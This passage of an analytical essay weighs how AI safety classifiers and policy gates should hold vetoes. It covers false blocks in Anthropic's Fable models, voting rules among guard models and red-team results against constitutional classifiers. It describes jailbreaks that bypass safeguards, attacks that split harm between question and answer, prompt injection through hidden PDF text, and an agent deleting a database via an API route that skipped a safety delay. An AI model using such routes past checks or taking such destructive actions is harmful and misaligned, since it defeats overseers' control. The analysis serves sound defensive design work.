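But hiding a block also makes each mistake more harmful. Someone who sees a fallback can use another model, or at least check the answer more carefully. An engineer who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on it and spend days looking for the fault. Users also can't report wrong blocks they don't notice, so the company loses one of its main ways of finding them. And because nobody can tell which answers are affected, even users the classifier never flags have reason to suspect that a poor answer was weakened,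 so trust can fall even when the false-positive rate is low.

Howard's and Ball's objections also apply to a visible limit. Anthropic competes with the developers it was restricting, so it could gain from blocking wrongly in this area even if safety was its real motive. Its estimate of the harm is therefore less persuasive than it would be for biological weapons, where it has no obvious commercial reason to block too much.

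Later evidence suggests that a visible block does not always need a wide margin. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists frontier AI development among the three areas where the company's false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026, though it gives no figures. In those three areas, Anthropic also charges for requests that its classifiers stop before the model has written anything. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks and makes probing more expensive, but legitimate users also pay it when a classifier stops their requests by mistake.

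### Export controls and a stricter classifier

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off the models for everyone.

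The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin and involved routine defensive work.

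Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. In the company's view, recalling models on that basis across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It also wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether officials feared this bypass itself or saw it as a sign of more serious ones to come.

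Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, working closely with the government. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

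If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the stricter classifier is hard to justify by the harm it prevents directly. An attacker could get the same help from a weaker model, so blocking the technique prevents little harm, while more of programmers' requests are wrongly blocked. The classifier makes more sense if the consequences of a miss include the official reaction. One reported bypass had led to every user losing access to the model, and a company that expects this to happen again has a reason to block even requests it considers harmless.

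### How Anthropic loosened the veto

The first large reduction in wrong blocks came in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. The classifier learns from a written set of rules that Anthropic calls a constitution. Over several weeks, the company rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and tested it again.

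After the update, 85% fewer biology requests fell back. This mainly helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back, by then to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version on September 1, describes the 85 percent as the drop in how often the classifier fires on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. In the August announcement, the figure covers all biology-related fallbacks, including correct ones. These are different measurements, though they could be close if nearly all the original fallbacks were harmless everyday questions.

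Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produced 60 percent fewer false positives. It also told Claude Code users to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session, a count that can include correct blocks. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which the earlier safeguards often blocked. Allowing a task reduces blocks even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

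The classifier also seemed to improve. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, it blocked significantly less purely defensive coding work, which Anthropic had never intended to block, than Fable 5's classifier had. It still blocked more of this work than the classifiers for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which is better at cyberattacks.

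### Which figures on misses are public?

The August announcement gives no miss rate for biology, before or after the update. Anthropic wrote only that it had verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. It attributes the drop in fallbacks to better discrimination, but without a miss rate, outsiders cannot check whether the update also let more harmful requests through.

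More is public about cybersecurity, though most of it comes from tests designed to break the safeguards:

- Before the June launch, an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial test.
- One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.
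- Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the ceiling of Anthropic's own test for recognizing harmful cyber requests.
- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and got no complete, working exploit from it alone. In four sessions the testers obtained one with help from a less capable model.
- An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan obtained useful information for two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Both were dual-use.

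These results are good evidence that the veto is hard to defeat. They do not measure the share of harmful requests that get through in normal use, because real attackers choose different requests and may have more time. The June announcement's figure of over 99 percent is even narrower, since it covers a single known technique.

Anthropic has published a detection rate for Fable 5 conversations, but for a monitor that has no veto. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had the model assess the safety of each conversation after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. A harmful conversation that both systems overlooked would not count as a miss. The method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that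 other methods had not identified, so Anthropic's other safeguards missed some harmful use, though not necessarily in the areas where Fable 5 has a veto.

### Earlier access, or a cost shifted to users?

Anthropic defends the broad biology veto by saying it allowed an earlier release. It estimates that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by "weeks or months". The veto seems better than a delay, because biologists whose questions fell back to Opus 4.8 still got answers from the best Claude model generally available before June 9, and people in other fields got a much better model.

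Releasing Fable 5 before the biology update was ready gave users roughly 40 more days of access. The update came 59 days after the launch, and the model was offline for 19 of those days. The update could have taken longer if Anthropic had held the model back, because Anthropic uses retained customer traffic to find false positives and would have had none from an unreleased model.

Critics can reply that Anthropic had alternatives besides a delay, such as rewriting the biology rules before the launch or putting more people on the work sooner. It doubled the staff working on Fable 5's safeguards only in the final month. Removing 85 percent of biology fallbacks took several weeks of work on rules and training data, which suggests that many of the original blocks came from unfinished work rather than from questions that are inherently hard to classify. Anthropic chose the release date and earned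 revenue from the release, while patients, students and security teams dealt with the mistaken blocks.

Some of these users were also worse off than if they had stayed with Opus 4.8. A developer whose program received a refusal got no answer, and a session that stopped in the middle of a task could waste the work already done. In cybersecurity, a wrong block can also delay fixing a real vulnerability, which may also harm people who have never used Fable.

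The argument for early release is strongest for everyday biology questions in Anthropic's own apps, where the fallback was visible and automatic and Anthropic soon narrowed the veto. It is much weaker for refusals through the API, which Anthropic could have made less disruptive at launch by turning the fallback on by default. It does not apply to the hidden limit, because the affected users could not tell that they were getting less than the model they had chosen.

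Six months after the launch, a virologist or penetration tester still has to use an Opus model for much of their work unless a verification program has given them wider access. Anthropic's help page, which now covers Fable 5.2, still describes the blocks as "intentionally broad". It warns of high fallback rates in cybersecurity and advises against using the models for professional biology research.

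## Should one objection be enough, or should several components vote?

Fable 5's classifiers covered different fields, and a flag from any one of them was enough to send a request to the weaker model. When several guard models check the same request, designers must choose how many have to flag it before the system blocks it (the k in a k-of-n rule). Requiring more flags reduces wrong blocks but lets more harmful requests through.

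### Counting objections

Suppose n guard models check a request independently, and each has the same probability q of objecting. Under a k-of-n rule, the system blocks the request with probability:

**P(block) = Σ (n choose j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n**

"n choose j" is the number of ways to pick j guard models out of n. For a harmless request, q is the false-positive rate and the sum is the chance of wrongly blocking it. For a harmful request, q is the detection rate and 1 minus the sum is the chance of missing it.

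Suppose three guard models each wrongly block 1 percent of harmless requests and miss 10 percent of harmful ones. If at least two must object to block a request, the system wrongly blocks a harmless request when exactly two models err (3 × 0.01² × 0.99) or all three do (0.01³), about 0.03 percent of the time. It misses a harmful request when at least two models fail to object (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), 2.8 percent of the time. The last column of the table gives the total loss per million requests if ten of them are harmful and H is 10,000 C.

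| Objections needed | Wrong blocks | Misses | Loss per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard model alone | 1% | 10% | 20,000 C |
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 0.1% | 29,800 C |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% | 3,100 C |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27.1% | 27,100 C |

Blocking when two of three components object produces fewer misses and fewer wrong blocks than using a single guard model. Giving each of the three a veto nearly eliminates misses, but the extra wrong blocks give this rule the highest total loss in the table. Its loss is lower than that of the two-of-three rule only when H exceeds about 109,000 C.

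### Voting in plant shutdown systems

Engineers make the same choice for chemical plants and refineries, where automatic systems shut down a process if sensors detect a danger such as excess pressure. In a one-out-of-two (1oo2) arrangement, either of two sensors can stop the plant. This arrangement rarely misses a real danger, but a false alarm from either sensor causes a shutdown. These false shutdowns, called spurious trips, interrupt production, and stopping and restarting a plant carries its own risks.

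In a two-out-of-three arrangement (2oo3), one faulty sensor can't shut the plant down by itself or prevent the other two from doing so. With the error rates used above, 1oo2 would miss 1 percent of dangers and trip falsely 1.99 percent of the time. 2oo3 would miss 2.8 percent and trip falsely 0.03 percent of the time, so false trips fall by a factor of about 67 while misses nearly triple.

These figures assume that sensors fail independently. Two pressure gauges on the same blocked pipe will both give a wrong reading, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Engineers can reduce the risk by using sensors that work on different principles, such as a pressure gauge and a thermometer.

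### When guard models make the same mistakes

Guard models can also fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers are wrong at the same time. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

**P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))**

A correlation of 0 means that two checkers' errors are independent, and a correlation of 1 means that, if their miss rates are equal, they miss exactly the same requests. Two guard models that each miss 10 percent of harmful requests will both miss 1 percent if their errors are independent, but 4.5 percent if the correlation is 0.39. Adding the second model as a veto holder therefore cuts misses by nine tenths in the first case and by roughly half in the second.

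Correlation also weakens rules that require two objections. If two guard models each wrongly object to 1 percent of harmless requests, both object to the same harmless request 0.01 percent of the time when their errors are independent, and 0.40 percent of the time when the correlation between their errors is 0.39. As the correlation approaches 1, every voting rule performs like a single guard model.

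#### How alike are language models' errors?

The average correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven model families on judging how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. A standard formula for the number of effectively independent votes is n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. It gives 2.2 for these nine judges, and adding more with the same average correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, against 71.8 percent for the best single judge, and on a second dataset it was 6.5 points less accurate than the best judge.

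*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Better guard models may therefore be less independent of each other.

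Most of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, so guard models' errors on harmful requests could be more or less correlated than it suggests. But developers often build guard models by retraining general language models, so they have reason to expect shared errors and to measure them.

Buying guard models from different companies may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge true and false claims, using probes that read the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing different model families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Differences in accuracy mattered more than whether the models came from different families.

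#### Why pairs are not enough

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs don't determine how often a larger group fails together. If each pair of the three guard models in the example has a correlation of 0.39, all three might miss together on anything from 0 to 4.5 percent of harmful requests. At 0 percent, giving each model a veto would leave no misses, but at 4.5 percent, a two-of-three vote would catch just as many harmful requests as three vetoes.

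A two-of-three vote could also miss up to 13.5 percent, which is worse than one guard model alone. This happens when every miss is shared by exactly two guard models, which outvote the third when it correctly objects.

Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 percent. Seventeen cases leave a wide margin of error, but a higher rate of shared failure than predicted matters for vetoes, because a single-objection rule fails exactly when every checker misses the same harmful request. Designers should measure how often that happens on a set of known harmful requests, rather than estimate it from pairwise correlations.

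*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but majority voting discards a correct answer that only a few models give. A single-objection rule would preserve every lone objection, whether correct or mistaken.

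*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) presents AEGIS, a guard system that takes a vote from several layers of a language model and raises an alarm only if enough of them flag the prompt. If 20 layers each wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless prompts and ten must agree, then by the paper's formula the false alarm rate is at most about 0.17 percent. The formula assumes that the layers' errors are approximately independent, which is a strong assumption for layers of the same model processing the same prompt. If the layers all erred on the same prompts, the rate would stay at 10 percent.

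### How much is a lone objection worth?

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares two ways for fallible people to screen projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every screener approves it, so each screener holds a veto. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and a second screener sees only the projects that the first rejected. If each screener approves a project with probability p, a hierarchy of two accepts it with probability p² and a polyarchy of two with probability p × (2 − p). The second probability is larger whenever screeners are fallible, so a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

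Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, then asked how many approvals a committee should require. The answer depends on the screeners' error rates and on a ratio that describes the incoming projects: the expected loss from bad ones divided by the expected gain from good ones. For requests to an AI system, the ratio is:

**(b × H) / ((1 − b) × C)**

If it is above 1, blocking every request is better than allowing every request. Sah and Stiglitz prove that the best number of approvals to require rises as the mix of projects gets worse. For guard models, this means that fewer objections should be enough to block a request when harmful requests are more common or more damaging.

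They also find that a larger committee should require more approvals, but by less than the number of members added, so the number of objections needed to block should rise too. With the error rates in the example and a ratio of 0.1, the best rule is to block on two objections in a committee of three and on three in a committee of five. If a designer keeps adding guard models and lets any one of them block, the system will eventually be too strict.

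This is because approvals are evidence too. In the example, an objection is 90 times as likely for a harmful request as for a harmless one (0.9 / 0.01), so it multiplies the odds of harm by 90. An approval divides them by 9.9 (0.99 / 0.1). One objection and two approvals together multiply the odds by 0.92, so the request is slightly less likely to be harmful than before anyone checked it. Blocking it makes sense only if the ratio is above about 1.09, and at that level blocking everything would already be better than allowing everything.

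A lone objection is much stronger evidence of harm if the other guard models look for different things. If the other two never check for the kind of harm that the first has flagged, their approvals provide no evidence about it, and the objection raises the odds that the request is harmful by the full factor of 90. With ten such harmful requests in a million, blocking is worthwhile once H exceeds about 1,100 C, roughly a hundredth of the earlier threshold. This supports giving Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity classifiers separate vetoes.

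Whether one objection should be enough also depends on error rates. Suppose three guard models each miss half of harmful requests but wrongly object to only 0.1 percent of harmless ones. If one objects and two approve, the odds that the request is harmful are still about 125 times higher than before the check. Designers can therefore justify a single veto even when guard models miss many harmful requests, provided that their objections are reliable.

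### The most pessimistic guard model decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any member can act alone. Each member wants to act only if the action benefits everyone, and estimates the benefit without bias but with some random error. The member with the highest estimate therefore decides for the group. If the action is harmful by one standard deviation of these errors, a single member would take it 16 percent of the time, while a group of four would take it about half the time.

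The same problem arises in reverse when any member can block an action, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can. Bostrom and colleagues call the two cases formally equivalent, "with merely the sign reversed". About half the time, at least one of four veto holders would block an action that is beneficial by one standard deviation. The outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate, and adding veto holders makes an extreme estimate more likely.

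One remedy is for each member to assume that its decision will change the outcome. A veto holder's objection does so only if everyone else approves, so it should treat its own low estimate as partly an error and object only when the estimate is low enough to outweigh the others' approval. In Bostrom and colleagues' numerical example, a lone decision maker should act when the estimated benefit is above 0. If each member can act alone, the threshold rises to 0.54 for two members and 1 for four. If each member holds a veto, it should object only when its estimate is below −0.54 in a group of two or −1 in a group of four.

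When several guard models hold vetoes, each needs a higher threshold for blocking. To keep the combined rate of wrong blocks at 1 percent, three independent guard models could each wrongly block no more than about 0.33 percent of harmless requests. Each would then miss more harmful requests, so the designers would have to check whether the three together still catch more of them than a single guard model with a 1 percent rate of wrong blocks.

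Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that members share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This can be slow or impossible for people, and they may still disagree afterwards. Guard models can share their scores almost instantly, so a designer can replace separate vetoes with one combined estimate.

### Voters who know the rule

So far each checker has reported its own judgment, but people may have reasons to vote against theirs. A criminal jury that must be unanimous to convict gives each juror a veto over conviction. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) show in *Convicting the Innocent* that when jurors vote strategically, this rule can increase both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, although many people expect it to protect the innocent while letting more of the guilty go free.

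Suppose a conviction requires all twelve jurors to vote guilty. Each juror forms an independent impression that is right 80 percent of the time, and the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other eleven vote guilty. If those eleven vote according to their impressions, the odds of guilt are more than a million to one, even after counting the remaining juror's impression that the defendant is innocent. That juror has a reason to vote guilty. But the other jurors can reason the same way, so their guilty votes are weaker evidence than they seem. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise as the jury grows.

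Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that real juries have two features the model leaves out. If jurors cannot agree, the result is a mistrial, so a lone holdout doesn't automatically acquit. Jurors also talk before they vote, so they need not infer each other's impressions. Coughlan shows that either feature makes honest voting an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, meaning that no juror gains by departing from it. Unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. But Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seemed to encourage discussion less than some people had thought.

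A trained classifier applies the same threshold under any voting rule, whether or not its vote is decisive, so the strategic problem does not arise within the classifier. Sah and Stiglitz's model is a better fit because it keeps each screener's error rates the same when the rule changes. Its other assumptions fit less well, because guard models differ in accuracy and their errors are often correlated.

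However, the people who set the thresholds do know the rule. Suppose three teams each run a guard model with a veto and a miss rate of 10 percent. If the models' errors are independent, the system misses 0.1 percent of harmful requests. One team raises its threshold to reduce complaints. Its model's miss rate rises to 30 percent, but the team expects the system's rate to rise only to 0.3 percent because the other two models are unchanged. If all three teams make the same decision separately, the system misses 2.7 percent. Companies can avoid this by having one group set all the thresholds and measure the whole system's errors.

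### What a lone dissent reveals about the others

Voters may also be under someone else's control. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* examines a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, that acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict. Dewan explains the rule as a defense against a ruler who controls the court. Such a ruler can make the judges convict unanimously whatever the facts, so a unanimous verdict may be evidence of control rather than guilt. A single dissent shows that the judges were free to disagree, which makes the majority's votes more credible.

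The same calculation applies when an attacker wants guard models to approve an action. Suppose three guard models judge independently and are each right 80 percent of the time. Three approvals multiply the odds that the action is harmless by 64, and two approvals with one objection multiply them by 4. If there is also a 20 percent chance that something has made all three approve regardless of the facts, three approvals multiply the odds by only about 3, so unanimous approval is weaker evidence of safety than a split vote. Dewan's model assumes that capture is equally likely for the guilty and the innocent. An attacker would mostly tamper with guard models to get harmful actions approved, which would make unanimous approval even weaker evidence.

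A lone dissenter is not necessarily right. In Dewan's court, a vote of 22 to 1 convicts because the dissent makes the other 22 votes trustworthy. By the same reasoning, a lone objection from a guard model would be a reason to believe the two approvals.

The conclusion changes if an attacker can capture only some of the voters. Dewan argues that for a court this is harder than capturing everyone, since the captor has to arrange a convincing dissent. For guard models it is probably easier, because an attack that fools two models built on the same language model may fail against a third that works differently, without the attacker arranging it. A successful attack would then produce a two-to-one vote in favor, and the objection may be the only result the attack did not corrupt. This is a good reason to give a veto to the component that an attacker can influence least, such as Chrome's critic.

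### From separate vetoes to a combined score

Anthropic has tried several of these arrangements in its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Either could block, so it was a one-out-of-two system.

In a two-month test of a prototype, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power. An updated version reduced the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent. It increased the computing power used by 23.7 percent and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase in refusals was not statistically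 significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

#### One classifier that reads both sides

Some attacks got past both vetoes by dividing the harmful meaning between the question and the answer, so that each looked harmless on its own. No voting rule could have fixed this, because neither classifier had the information it needed to detect the harm. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. Testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt, but the new classifier needed 50 percent more computing power than the pair.

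To reduce computing costs, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes the roughly 10 percent it flags to a larger one, which decides whether to block them. The system therefore blocks an exchange only if both classifiers object. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms this is a polyarchy, because approval by either classifier is final and the second sees only what the first has flagged.

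Requiring two objections usually increases misses, but designers can limit the increase by making the first classifier very sensitive. If the first misses 1 percent of harmful exchanges and the second misses 10 percent, the two together miss 10.9 percent when their errors are independent, only slightly more than the second alone. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because each one leads to a second check rather than an immediate refusal.

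#### The weighted ensemble

The final system's first stage is a probe, which is almost free to run because the main model has already done most of the computation. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score**

The scores are logits, the logarithms of the odds of harm. If the probe's score corresponds to a 99 percent chance of harm and the classifier's to 10 percent, the combined score corresponds to about 82 percent. If the probe's falls to 90 percent, the combined figure falls to about 55 percent. A simple vote would treat both cases as one objection against one approval, but the weighted ensemble also accounts for the strength of each objection. After escalation, neither component has a veto on its own, but together they can veto the main model.

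The probe and the classifier also work well together because they read different kinds of evidence and their errors are less alike. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining two external classifiers, which read the same text, improved results only modestly. Adding the probe to one of them improved results much more and took less compute.

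The table compares the four systems. Computing use is relative to the original pair of classifiers. A weakness is serious if an attack using it got substantially detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | What can block | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Either one | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
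| Exchange classifier | One classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Second classifier, if the first flags | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Combined score, if the probe flags | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The drop in computing use is large and clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1 percent as much computing power as the main model. Part of the reduction came from newer models and more efficient software, not from the cascade itself.

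The evidence on robustness is weaker because testers found so few serious vulnerabilities: 13 in the original pair, two in the exchange classifier, five in the cascade and one in the final system. The differences between the last three could be due to chance. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Participants in the cascade's bounty program also found none, but experts outside the program later broke the cascade with substantial effort and automated tools.

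Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent reported for the first version in 2025. But the original pair refused 0.073 percent of the same kind of production traffic, so the reduction was closer to a third. The final system refused slightly more than the cascade but used about an eighth of the computing power.

The probe can still let a harmful exchange through on its own, because the system never consults the second classifier when the probe gives a low score. Designers who use a cascade therefore have to test the first stage mainly for harmful exchanges it misses, even though it cannot block anything by itself.

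## Is a fixed rule, a trained classifier or a person the better veto holder?

Anthropic's probe and classifier are trained models, but a fixed rule or a person can also hold a veto. Computer security has had a standard for components with veto power since the 1970s.

### Three demands on a reference monitor

In 1972, a panel of experts advised the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances would share. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, describes the main threat as a malicious user who runs programs on the shared machine to take over its operating system. The proposed defense became known as a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. It has to meet three demands:

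- It is tamper-proof, so the programs it restricts can't change it or its rules.
- The system always consults it, and no other route leads to the data.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works correctly.

The third demand reflects the limits of testing. Anderson notes that every known attempt by expert teams to break into existing systems had succeeded. Even a failed attempt would have shown only that one team had found no flaw, so to rule flaws out, someone has to be able to check the whole mechanism.

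The second demand is easy to break by accident. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions did not protect PocketOS because the agent used an older API route that bypassed the delay.

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed a related idea in control engineering called Simplex. Normally, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs a machine, such as an aircraft. The backup is a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified. A switching rule tracks the machine's state and gives control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller couldn't recover. Engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the switching rule, even if the complex controller contains faults.

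Simplex provides more than a veto, because the simple controller takes over the job. It also needs a boundary that engineers can calculate, as they can for an aircraft because equations describe how it moves. A company's software has no such equations, but parts of it have a rough equivalent of the boundary. Claude Code's agent can edit files inside the user's project without a classifier check, partly because version control lets the user review the changes. Mistakes there are usually recoverable, so the agent's judgment matters less.

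### What a fixed rule can guarantee

The AI component closest to a reference monitor is a deterministic policy gate, a program that applies fixed rules and always gives the same answer to the same input. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe one that works in three steps:

1. The language model proposes a typed action. It picks an action from a finite list, such as "send email", and fills in fixed fields for the recipient, subject and body.
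2. The gate, which contains no language model, checks the proposal against the policy. It uses the action, its fields and the context, such as the user's identity and the confidentiality labels on the data, and returns "allow" or "deny".
3. If the answer is "allow", a trusted program turns the proposal into a real command. The language model never sends privileged commands itself.

An attacker might hide text in a PDF that tells the agent to email out the user's private key. The text may fool the model into proposing the email, but the gate still denies it because the key is labeled "confidential" and nobody has cleared it for release.

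Bhattarai and Vu prove that if the gate works correctly and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause a denied action to run. The proof is short because its conditions are close to the definition of a reference monitor. The result is still useful because it holds even if an attacker fully controls the model.

#### Harm through permitted actions

The guarantee covers authorization, meaning which actions the policy permits, but not harm done through permitted actions. Someone allowed to send email can send a harmful message, and a gate whose policy allowed any deletion with a valid token would have let the agent delete PocketOS's database.

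Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, measured how many attacks a fixed rule can miss. Their system, AgentWarden, always blocks certain tools, including the one that runs shell commands. In a test with 500 tasks, it stopped all 78 attempts to run shell commands or start new agent sessions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads, attacks succeeded 90.3 percent of the time without AgentWarden and 88.9 percent with it. In the banking tasks, the rate stayed at 92.4 percent.

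A ban on shell commands does not stop an agent from paying the wrong account if the agent needs the payment tool for its work. A list of approved payees might, but someone would have to keep the list up to date, and the gate would wrongly block every new payee until someone added them.

Some policies can't be turned into exact rules. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a guard can avoid both misses and wrong blocks if and only if some algorithm can tell whether any given text breaks the policy. A ban on emails to addresses outside the company meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would ever delete customer data does not, because no algorithm can work out what every possible program will do. A guard that blocks everything forbidden under a policy like the second must also block infinitely many permitted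 outputs. The theorem does not establish how often errors occur in practice.

A strong argument for typed actions is that anyone writing a rule to match the text of a command has to anticipate every way the command can be written. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a rule requiring approval for commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, misses the command when a directory option comes between the two words. With a typed "push" action, the rule doesn't depend on how the command is worded.

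### The price of a strict gate

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured the drawbacks of such an arrangement. One component plans actions, a policy gate approves or rejects them, an executor runs the approved ones and an auditor reviews the records. The table shows four versions of the system. The attacks are 117 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, for example by writing a file path in an unusual way, and the harmless tasks are 54 routine operations.

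| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full system without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full system with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last step, a sandbox run by the operating system, accounts for the final drop in attacks and all the wrong denials. The sandbox also applies fixed rules, but to the file that a command actually reaches, however the command spells the path. The wrong denials arose because the sandbox let the agent write to fewer places than the gate did, so matching their write permissions more closely could remove some of them. With only six wrong denials in 54 tasks, the true rate could be from about 5 to 22 percent.

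An approval in this system works only once, and only for the exact bytes that the gate checked. In an earlier version, an agent could get a file approved, replace its contents and then run it. After the executor began rechecking the file just before running it, the system blocked 90.3 percent of attacks on the approval process, up from 61.3 percent.

Jing also tried the simpler alternative of telling language models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Overall, three models permitted 78.1 percent of dangerous operations. That figure overstates how often they permitted danger outright, because it counts a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request. The models were also inconsistent. Each answered every case five times, and all five answers agreed in only 49 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model. A deterministic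 gate gives the same answer every time it receives the same input.

The gate and the rest of the system consist of 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules. One person could read them in a day, but they still contained four defects. Jing found all four by running attacks, not by reviewing the design. One was a programming error that made two kinds of request fail every time, which looked like strictness. Anderson's third demand, that the component be small enough to verify, is therefore only a precondition, because someone still has to verify it.

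The 7.7 percent figure for the sandbox comes from a simplified model of it. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, five of the 66 relevant attacks took effect, or 7.6 percent, and one of those five deleted a file on another drive without triggering any denial. None of the five was among the five that the simplified model had predicted, so the two percentages agree largely by coincidence.

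### How Claude Code's classifier decides

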